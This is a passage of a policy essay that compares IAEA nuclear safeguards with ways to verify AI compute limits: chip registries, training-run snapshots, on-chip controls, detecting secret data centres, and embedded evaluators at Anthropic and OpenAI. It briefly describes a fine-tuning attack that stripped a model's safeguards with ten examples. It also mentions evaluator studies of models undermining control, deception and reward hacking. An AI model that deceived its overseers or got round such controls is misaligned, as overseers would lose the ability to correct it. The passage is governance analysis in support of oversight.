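| Production of bomb material | Very large training runs | The product is a file that anyone who has it can copy |
| The operator's accounts | Logs of training runs | Inspectors have to check calculations instead of weighing material |
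| Seals and cameras | Security features built into chips | The owner can try to defeat them in private |

Sastry and colleagues also compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. This is more accurate in one respect, because a chip does the processing and is not the material being processed. It also shows the main weakness of counting chips, which is that a company can break a limit on training without removing a chip from its rack. Inspectors could count every chip correctly and still miss the violation.

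Customs officers cannot find AI chips with radiation detectors, and chips lack the physical and chemical signatures that help inspectors identify uranium. Leaked model weights are a bigger problem. Sastry and colleagues find no clear nuclear parallel for them, since someone with a leaked bomb design still needs plutonium.

A chip count keeps some value after a model leaks, because running the model also takes compute. One copy needs far less than training did, but a company or an army that wants to run a million copies needs a lot of chips. This limit mostly doesn't apply to smaller models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the public platform Hugging Face had more than two million models by 2025, and that free software can run compressed versions of many models on ordinary computers.

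Counting operations is also a poor way to measure how much work models can do. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### How much there is to count

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of the world's AI chips. Because chips vary so much in computing power, it converts them into "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, a chip that came out in 2022. For example, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, a type of chip Google uses, in the third quarter of 2026, and Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates their combined power at that of 2 million H100s. The IAEA similarly counts the uranium-235 in a batch instead of the batch's total weight.

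Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of all AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide most of the rest, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's figures. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it grew faster in 2023, by roughly sixfold.

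A few companies hold most of these chips. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. At the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 per cent of the world's total, by Epoch AI's count. If the United States admitted its inspectors, an AI inspectorate could cover most of the world's compute by dealing with five companies, whereas the IAEA has to deal with some 190 states and 1,300 locations.

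### Registries and reports

In a chip registry, factories would record each advanced chip they made, and owners would report every sale, move and disposal. Sastry and colleagues include an international registry among their illustrative policies. Chips are easier to account for than nuclear powders and liquids because, like a power station's fuel assemblies, they are separate items that can carry serial numbers. The number of chips on record should therefore match the number that exist exactly.

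Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips to test an owner's records. If a data centre should hold 100,000 chips and its owner has secretly moved 3,600 of them elsewhere, an inspector who checks 63 positions at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing. The owner might fill the gaps with fakes, or borrow chips from another site for the day. To prevent both, manufacturers could give every chip a secret key that lets inspectors verify its identity electronically, and inspectors could visit several sites at once.

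A registry works less well for chips that disappear before they reach a declared data centre. Gomes describes a smuggling network that the US Department of Justice had broken up by December 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, the network smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. A registry would have helped investigators notice that the chips never arrived, but not find them.

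Organizations can publish estimates without anyone's permission, as Epoch AI now does for chip imports by country. These estimates can show roughly how much compute a country has, but not who holds a particular chip or what it is being used for.

Governments have so far relied mainly on reports from developers. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure that year in a law on frontier models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and imposes additional duties on its developer. In July 2025 the European Commission added a lower figure, 10²³, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. None of these rules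 gives inspectors an independent count of chips to check developers' reports against.

### Checking a past training run

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to check such declarations. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a log of each training run with its data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would later collect snapshots from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run each snapshot came from. They could test the log by repeating a short stretch of training and comparing the result with the next set of saved weights. Shavit also wanted governments to monitor the chip supply so that nobody could assemble a large cluster of unregistered chips.

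Repeating a stretch of training does not give exactly the same weights, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors would have to accept small discrepancies, but not ones large enough to let a developer insert other work undetected. They would also need to use the developer's data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets.

It might seem simpler to draw up a balance, as the IAEA does for plutonium:

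*compute unaccounted for = operations the chips performed − operations in the logs*

This has the same weakness as the balance at a large reprocessing plant. Chips never run at full speed for long, because they wait for data and break down, so inspectors would have to estimate their average rate of use. Suppose a data centre has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If inspectors misjudged the rate by five percentage points over 90 days, the error would be about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for two secret runs at the 10²⁶ threshold.

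Random snapshots work much better. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations spread over 90 days would occupy about 32,000 of those 700,000 chips. An inspector with 49 snapshots, taken from random chips at random times, would have a 90 per cent chance of having at least one from the secret run. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the chips. An operator could also use every chip for just a few days and escape detection if no snapshot was taken on those days, so inspectors would need frequent snapshots.

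In another 2023 paper, Mauricio Baker examined the precedents from nuclear arms control. He concluded that the problems of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed before, but only with substantial preparation. Governments would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a partial verification system that they could extend quickly once they had the political will.

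A year later, Sastry and colleagues thought the techniques then available for monitoring what chips were doing would probably be too intrusive to use between states. Even an inspector who only counted chips might see something sensitive. They suggested trials modelled on the American-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which dealt with nuclear tests.

### Features built into chips

Features built into chips could do some of the inspectors' work. Designers have proposed them for several purposes, and some are much closer to use than others.

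The most advanced technique is confidential computing, in which a chip runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can also produce a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running. Nvidia has offered this since the H100, mainly to customers who want to keep their data secret from a cloud provider. An inspectorate could use it to confirm, without seeing the data, that a data centre was running an approved program.

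Another feature would show roughly where a chip is. The chip answers a message from a server at a known location, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. In 2025, Nvidia developed optional software that estimates location from these response times. This could help exporters find smuggled chips, although an owner hiding a chip can leave the software off or disconnect the chip from the internet.

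Other proposals would prevent forbidden training, not just detect it. Manufacturers could limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which would make very large training runs impractical without affecting small jobs. Chips might also work on a large run only after several parties had approved it. FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", is a design for a secure module that would check and enforce such rules on the chip. Gomes wants to use it to log training runs and to cap the compute available for work that the chip has not verified. He would put an international body similar to the IAEA in charge, and argues that this would let poorer countries keep using open-weight models more safely.

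Gomes acknowledges that the chips already in use are a problem because most lack the necessary features. New chips will soon outnumber them. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, in two years all the AI compute sold so far will be only about a sixth of the total. But that sixth will still be a lot of compute, and better training methods will let its owners do more with it.

A remote switch for the world's AI chips would also be dangerous. A government that controlled it could shut down a rival's hospitals and banks as well as its training runs, and a hacker might be able to do the same. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and using such controls only where the danger justifies acting in advance. A state that buys foreign chips will probably want more than that, such as a say in when anyone may use the switch.

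### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA's significant quantity, 8 kg for plutonium, gives inspectors an amount to look for. One can calculate a similar figure for chips. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, runs at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds:

*chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million) ≈ 32,000*

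Training methods improve, however. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that the number of operations needed for the same result falls about threefold a year. After two years, a developer could get that result with a ninth of the operations, and about 3,600 chips would be enough. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb hardly changes, so although critics think the IAEA's 8 kg threshold was too high from the start, it does not become less accurate each year.

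These numbers are only an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on the inputs. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer chips are faster than the H100. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. With the same assumptions of 90 days and 40 per cent use, the results are:

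| Training run | Chips needed now | Chips for the same result in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations on H100s | 32,000 | 3,600 |
| 10²⁶ operations on recent TPUs | 13,000 | 1,400 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations on H100s | 161,000 | 18,000 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations on recent TPUs | 64,000 | 7,100 |

A developer with more chips can also finish a training run sooner. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest data centres, Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. It could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four days. The IAEA's timeliness goal for plutonium is one month, so an inspectorate that visited this data centre every month could arrive more than three weeks after a forbidden run had ended. The problem is growing, because the size of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according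 to Epoch AI.

AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each (Epoch AI, *What you need to know about AI chips*, 2026). At $30,000 apiece, the $160 million in the smuggling case would buy about 5,300. That is far too few for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but after two years of efficiency gains it would be more than enough to match that run's result.

An agency could respond by lowering its threshold threefold every year. After four years it would be looking for clusters of about 400 H100s, and after six years for clusters of about 44, which a small company or a university department could own. The number of places to inspect would become unmanageable long before then. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls on compute may determine when a capability spreads and who gets it first, but not whether it spreads. They think society would have to use the time before then to prepare.

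The threefold figure may overstate the gains for a developer with a few hundred chips. Many new methods save little compute on small training runs and much more on large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. Smaller gains would slow the spread of a capability to the smallest clusters. They would do less to stop someone with 3,600 chips, who could still carry out a run of about 10²⁵ operations, the scale at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

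### How quickly a threshold goes stale

A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. As training methods improve, developers can build dangerous models without reaching it. The largest training runs have also grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate, so more and more ordinary commercial models exceed it. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is already a fiftieth of the Grok 4 figure. If regulators raise the threshold to spare ordinary models, more of the dangerous ones will fall below it.

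New data suggest that the pace can also change abruptly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on some of its own computer code. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

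Suppose a regulator in early 2026 had set a limit 0.044 below the best model's loss, expecting developers to take two years to reach it. At the new rate, they would have reached it in less than three and a half months.

The loss probably fell partly because OpenAI trained with more compute and partly because its methods improved. A limit on operations would have caught the larger runs but missed the gains from better methods, so such a limit does not necessarily become outdated seven times as fast now. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of delayed research and unused compute at once. If so, the sudden drop is partly a one-off.

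There are also doubts about the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact, and notes that OpenAI had little text to test on. Broader measures of capability do not show the same break. METR researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

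A threefold gain a year is therefore still a reasonable planning assumption, but an agency should not rely on it for long. Even an annual review could come too late. A better rule would require a review whenever a new model beat the expected trend by an agreed margin. Developers would then have to report their results as well as their compute.

### Limiting the result instead of the compute

OpenAI wants to go further and base limits on the loss itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies agree on a level they will not cross until they have better ways to understand and monitor their models. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss of OpenAI's models reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Sam Altman has presented the idea as a way to carry out the White House accord, in which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards.

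A limit on loss accounts for better methods as well as larger runs. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz called the measure "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

But loss measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss scores, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length, so a limit on loss alone would have missed it.

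Companies' figures are not comparable either. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models divide the same text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a common limit than they are, as Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference, but every developer would also have to use the same test, on text none of them had trained on. An international agency could keep such a text secret and supervise the testing, much as the IAEA tests an operator's instruments with a standard of its own.

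A limit on loss would also be harder to verify than a limit on chips. Once inspectors are inside the building, they can count chips without the developer's help, but they can measure a model's loss only if the developer lets them run the right model, and a company could submit a weaker one. Checks on training runs would make this swap harder, since snapshots from the chips could reveal that a stronger model existed. The two limits therefore work best together.

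### Is there a line to negotiate?

A compute threshold does not resolve the objection that AI has no clear line between safe and dangerous use, because you cannot tell from the number of operations used to train a model how its owner intends to use it.

The historian Röhrlich replies that governments had to negotiate the nuclear thresholds too, and that they adopted the instruments they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. The IAEA's definitions support this, since it counts uranium as highly enriched well below the level typical of weapons and took its significant quantities from provisional guidelines.

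These examples show that a threshold can be useful for deciding when to examine a model more closely, even if it doesn't mark the exact point where danger begins. The EU uses 10²⁵ operations this way. It presumes that a model trained with more computation than that poses systemic risk, but the developer can argue that it doesn't. Negotiators could agree on a similar trigger for international inspection without first agreeing on what a dangerous model is.

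The reply is weaker on what happens after a model passes inspection. Turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes months, but removing a model's safeguards takes almost no compute. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, published in 2024, that undermined an OpenAI model's safeguards by training it further on ten examples, for less than $0.20. The same attack worked on an open-weight model. Under the EU's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification is significant, and this one is far too small.

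Governments cannot fix that by negotiating a lower compute threshold, because no threshold would be low enough to catch such a change. They could still usefully negotiate a threshold for training new frontier models, because those runs are large and there are few developers. To control what people do with finished models, they would need other rules, such as security requirements for the weights and conditions on their release.

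## Finding what was not declared

Inspectors who count plutonium or chips can check only what someone has shown them. Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on the plants that governments had declared, so a government that wanted a bomb could build another plant without declaring it.

A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers both the material a state has declared and any it has failed to report. It lets the IAEA ask for a special inspection beyond the declared locations if the agency has reason to think its information is incomplete. But routine inspectors could enter only declared locations, and the IAEA almost never used special inspections.

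Rosenthal and colleagues write that nobody has detected or reported a meaningful diversion of declared material under an NPT safeguards agreement. States that wanted weapons generally worked at secret sites unconnected to the declared ones. Accounting may well have deterred them from using their declared plants, but by itself it would have missed most of their weapons work.

### Iraq before 1991

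Iraq belonged to the NPT, and IAEA inspectors routinely visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without detecting a weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the inspectors discovered that Iraq had been doing secret enrichment work in buildings next to the ones they inspected. Iraqi scientists had also separated plutonium from uranium they had irradiated without reporting it. The agency had known of almost none of the programme's other sites. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told a US Senate committee that the undeclared enrichment programmes were "in the billion-dollar range".

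The inspectors' routine access covered particular buildings at Tuwaitha, and they had no general right to look inside the others, so they had not necessarily been careless.

The IAEA's inspectors uncovered Iraq's undeclared nuclear programme using powers that no safeguards agreement provides. In April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to let the inspectors go anywhere at any time and destroy or remove equipment for making weapons. They still could not search the whole country, so they relied on other governments to suggest where to look.

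### North Korea in 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. The treaty gave it eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but North Korea took until April 1992. In the meantime it ran a reactor and separated plutonium from the spent fuel with no inspectors present. In its first declaration to the IAEA, it reported reprocessing only a limited number of fuel rods.

Inspectors can estimate when someone separated a sample of plutonium by measuring how much of the element americium it contains. The separation, called reprocessing, removes americium, which then steadily builds up again as one form of plutonium decays into it. The agency analysed plutonium and environmental samples from North Korea and found signs of more reprocessing than the government had declared.

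The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures that appeared to store waste from reprocessing. Samples of the waste would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea had really produced. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both sites, and North Korea refused. The agency's Board of Governors, which had seen the images, reported North Korea to the Security Council that April.

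The agency caught a false declaration within a year of starting inspections, but without access to the two sites it could not determine how much plutonium was missing.

### South Africa opens its records

South Africa decided in 1989 to stop making nuclear weapons, and by the end of 1990 it had taken its bombs apart. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and in October sent the IAEA its first declaration, which listed large quantities of highly enriched uranium. South Africa had run an enrichment plant without inspection for many years, so the agency had to find out whether the list was complete.

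Inspectors reconstructed the production history from operating records, uranium mining and equipment imports. They interviewed managers, scientists and technicians, took environmental samples, and visited many places that the safeguards agreement did not require South Africa to open. In September 1992 the agency reported "no evidence" that the declared inventory was incomplete.

South Africa had still not admitted to having built bombs, and its agreement did not require it to. In 1993 it announced that it had built and dismantled them (seven, by Rosenthal and colleagues' count). The agency then returned with experts from nuclear-weapon states to confirm that the programme was over. Among other things, it supervised work to make the test shafts in the Kalahari desert unusable.

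According to Rosenthal and colleagues, this convinced the IAEA that it could judge the full range of any state's nuclear activities if it had the same information and access. That is a big condition, because South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it, whereas North Korea was refusing to open two sites at about the same time.

### What the agency could already do

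Blix asked for inspections with "sharper teeth", meaning more information and wider access. The agency first looked for powers it already had.

One method was environmental sampling. Plants that process uranium or plutonium release microscopic particles, which settle on surfaces and are very hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe the surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures which forms of uranium or plutonium the particles contain. If a state says it has made only reactor fuel, a particle of weapons-grade uranium is strong evidence against that claim. The IAEA's lawyers and technical staff concluded that existing agreements allowed sampling wherever inspectors had access. The agency commissioned its own clean laboratory and set up a network of others in member states.

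Blix also wanted the Board to encourage governments to supply intelligence. The Board has never endorsed or rejected the practice, but it has become common. Using intelligence makes the agency dependent on what governments choose to share, and governments can be wrong. In 2002 the United States said Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but the inspectors who returned that winter found no evidence of it. Samples that inspectors take themselves are better evidence than a tip, although inspectors may need a tip to know where to look.

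In February 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could carry out special inspections but said it expected them to be rare. They have been, and the agency has usually negotiated access informally instead, as it did in Egypt, Iran, South Korea and Syria.

The Board also changed the rules on new plants that year. Until then, a state had to report a new plant only 60 to 90 days before nuclear material arrived, when the building might already be finished. The new rule, which still applies today, required states to report a plant when they decided to build it, so a state that kept a construction site secret would be breaking its agreement before any nuclear material arrived. By early 2003 every state with nuclear activities had accepted the change.

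### The Additional Protocol

The agency still needed a legal right to see more. About 80 countries negotiated the model for the Additional Protocol, and the Board adopted it in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must describe every building on its nuclear sites. It must also report its uranium mines, its research on making and reprocessing nuclear fuel, its exports of specialised equipment, and the factories that make some of that equipment. Inspectors' rights depend on the kind of place they want to visit.

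| Place | When inspectors may go | What they may do there |
|---|---|---|
| Any building on a nuclear site | On short notice, without giving a reason | Use the full range of inspection methods |
| A related workplace with no nuclear material, such as a factory for reactor control rods | After putting a question to the state in writing | Use the full range of methods |
| Anywhere else in the country | To settle a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples, then use radiation detectors and other instruments if the question remains |

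The usual notice is 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already visiting the site. With these rights, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the neighbouring buildings. Rosenthal and colleagues think the inspectors would have detected the secret work there.

Several delegations wanted to make inspectors' access subject to each country's laws and constitution. The others refused, because a government could then keep inspectors out by passing a law. They compromised on private property and private research. Where there is no nuclear material, a state that cannot provide access must try to satisfy the agency in some other way. For research in which the government has no part, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out and report what is going on.

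A state may also hide commercial secrets, or details that would help others make weapons, as long as inspectors can still carry out their checks. The negotiators rejected a similar exception for classified information, since a government can classify whatever it likes. An AI agreement would need the same distinction. An AI company has good reason to hide its model weights from inspectors, but a general exception for national security could exempt an entire frontier laboratory from inspection.

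The Protocol gives the agency fewer powers than it had in Iraq after the war. Inspectors may not check a state's wider declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so they have to be selective. They cannot destroy anything. They can take samples across a whole region to look for an unknown plant only if the Board first approves the method, which it had not done by 2019. European governments had doubted the value of such sampling because wind or a river might carry particles across a border and bring suspicion on the wrong country.

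### Who has accepted it

By 30 June 2025 the Protocol was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA, while 47 others had a safeguards agreement but no Protocol. Guinea and Somalia brought theirs into force in 2026. The EU calls the Protocol and a comprehensive agreement together "the current verification standard", but no state has to accept the Protocol. The NPT's members might have strengthened the standard at their 2026 review conference, but it ended on 22 May without an agreed document, for the third time in a row (*International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, 2026).

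During the negotiations, Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries did not want new inspections on top of the old ones. Germany also had the same worry about its companies as in the 1960s, and changed its position only after President Clinton personally appealed to Chancellor Kohl. Countries with little nuclear industry feared that the agency would pay for the inspections with money meant for technical assistance.

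Fairness has been the main objection since then. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out further commitments of this kind until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, and Egypt has long objected to doing more while Israel remains outside the NPT. All five nuclear-weapon states have a Protocol, but they did not have to accept every provision. Some smaller countries may simply lack the officials to prepare the paperwork, which would explain why the agency offers them legal and technical help.

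A state that signs a Protocol may still not be bound by it. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran signed its Protocol in December 2003 and applied it voluntarily, but never brought it into force.

### Forty years late

The IAEA went forty years without a legal instrument designed to find secret nuclear work, and a gap in the law explains only part of that delay. The agreements of the early 1970s already gave the agency the right to conduct special inspections and, by its own later interpretation, to take environmental samples. Governments did not press it to use these powers until the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme had embarrassed both them and the agency.

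A new AI agency would not have to repeat this, because it could copy the finished rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention did something similar. Its text, completed in 1992, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" wherever it suspects a violation, and inspectors can arrive within 12 hours of giving notice (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). But its negotiators finished just after the discoveries in Iraq, so they too had a recent failure to learn from. Challenge inspections have also proved hard to use. Wasil notes that no official investigation by the convention's inspectorate followed when the United States concluded in 2024 that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

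An AI agency might therefore obtain strong formal powers and still not use them until after a disaster. Making unscheduled visits routine from the first year could reduce that risk, because asking for one would not amount to an accusation. The Additional Protocol does this on nuclear sites, where inspectors need no grounds for suspicion to make a visit.

### Signs of a secret data centre

The search for secret nuclear work succeeded when the work left physical traces, inspectors could get close enough to sample them, and a government with good satellites was willing to help. Wasil points out that a plan to confine the most advanced AI research to one joint laboratory would also depend on detecting unauthorised projects elsewhere. Large data centres leave traces too, some of them much easier to see than those of an enrichment plant.

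Electricity is the clearest example. The 32,000 H100 chips needed for a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations each draw up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with their share of the servers, networking and cooling:

*32,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 45 megawatts*

That is about as much as 37,000 American homes use on average. By contrast, a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year might need only a few hundred kilowatts.

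| Sign | Secret centrifuge plant | Secret data centre for the run above |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | A few hundred kilowatts at most | About 45 megawatts |
| Heat | Little | Nearly all of the electricity, released as waste heat |
| Construction | A modest building, possibly underground | A large power connection and cooling equipment |
| Purchases | Special metals, motors and vacuum equipment | Chips costing about $1 billion, from very few makers |
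| Particles | Traces of enriched uranium | None |
| People | Specialists in enrichment | AI engineers and technicians |

Outsiders can already see much of this. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest AI data centres from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Building a data centre takes far longer than a training run, so detecting construction gives more warning.

Chip sales are the next best sign. At $30,000 each, 32,000 chips would cost about $960 million, six times the value of the known shipments by a smuggling network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025.

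These signs weaken as training methods improve. If the same result takes 3,600 chips in two years, the data centre will need about 5 megawatts and a little over $100 million worth of chips. Many factories and ordinary data centres use that much electricity. An agency could probably find a secret project as large as today's frontier projects, but it would have much more trouble finding one that matched the frontier results of two years earlier.

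A bigger problem is that AI has no equivalent of the particle of enriched uranium, which shows what a plant has been doing. Heat and electricity use show that a building contains many working computers, but not whether they are training a forbidden model, forecasting the weather or serving customers. One remedy would be to follow the nuclear rule of 1992 and oblige states to declare every data centre above a certain size before building it. An undeclared one would then be a violation whatever it was running, so inspectors would not need to guess its purpose from outside.

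People can supply information that satellites cannot. Wasil says that Iranian whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear work, and interviews in South Africa helped inspectors understand the records. A large AI project needs many engineers, some of whom would know what they were training and might object to it. They would need a safe way to report it to an inspectorate, and reporting would be much riskier for an employee in an authoritarian state than for one in California.

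The agency would also depend on a few governments for much of its intelligence. In the North Korean case, the United States supplied the images and was not under suspicion. In AI, the United States and China have the strongest reasons to watch each other, and each would probably distrust evidence the other had selected. Commercial satellite images would help, since any member could buy the same ones and check them.

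But a company could break an agreement without a secret building. It could do forbidden work in a known data centre, as Iraq did at its known nuclear site at Tuwaitha. Nothing visible from outside would change, so someone would have to be inside the company to find the violation.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have recently begun to let outside evaluators in. For years, evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. This resembles inspecting only the buildings a country has declared, because it can miss much of what goes wrong earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing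 it, and that much depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model cannot reveal.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows that information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions.

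Сизов (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

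OpenAI followed with a narrower arrangement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge. Ten days later, the company published its principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before anyone published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works on site within an agreed scope. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

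According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six people from Apollo Research are spending four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. They look for such attempts in training, in tests and in the company's internal use of its models, and also ask whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind them. Apollo Research insisted on being allowed to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Readers who do not know what the evaluators could see cannot tell how far to trust a report that finds no problems.

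*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller task, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests by Transluce, a research organisation. The aim is to find out how well the tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly.

| | IAEA in a state with a Protocol | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
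|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Binding agreement with the state | The company's consent | The company's consent | The company's consent |
| Duration | While the agreement is in force | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| May see | Nuclear sites, related workplaces and, to settle a question, other places | Roughly what the company's risk teams see | Training, tests and internal use, within an agreed scope | Internal alignment tests |
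| May publish | Yearly conclusions, with details kept confidential | Its own assessments | Its findings and the limits of its access | Its assessment of the tests |
| Host may withhold | Commercial or weapons-related details, if inspectors can still settle their question | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information and anything outside the scope | Confidential information and anything outside the scope |

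Many researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but agrees that they don't have employee-level access. A fixed scope seriously limits any search for undeclared work, because the company decides in advance what evaluators can inspect.

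Anthropic's arrangement goes further, and in some ways it gives METR better access than an IAEA inspector has. METR's staff are there all the time, can talk to employees informally and can publish in detail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, that besides access, evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

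Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Critics reject the comparison. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to give up the audit.

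Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which answer part of the criticism. A company that merely wanted a favourable report would probably have kept a veto over publication. The point about authority still stands, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR also has no right to enter any company that has not invited it.

Anthropic and OpenAI are currently closer to South Africa's position than to North Korea's, since they have invited outsiders in and want the public to believe the results. Nobody yet knows what will happen when an evaluator asks for something that a company badly wants to keep hidden. When North Korea refused a special inspection in February 1993, the case reached the Security Council within about two months. If either company refused a similar request, the evaluators could complain in public, but no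 international body could order the company to let them in.

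## Acting on violations, and whether proliferation was limited

The IAEA could take North Korea's refusal to the UN Security Council in 1993 because its Statute sets out what to do about a violation. Inspectors report it, the agency's Board of Governors judges it, and the Security Council may punish it. Governments make the decision at the last two steps, and they may prefer to do nothing.

### From the inspectors to the Security Council

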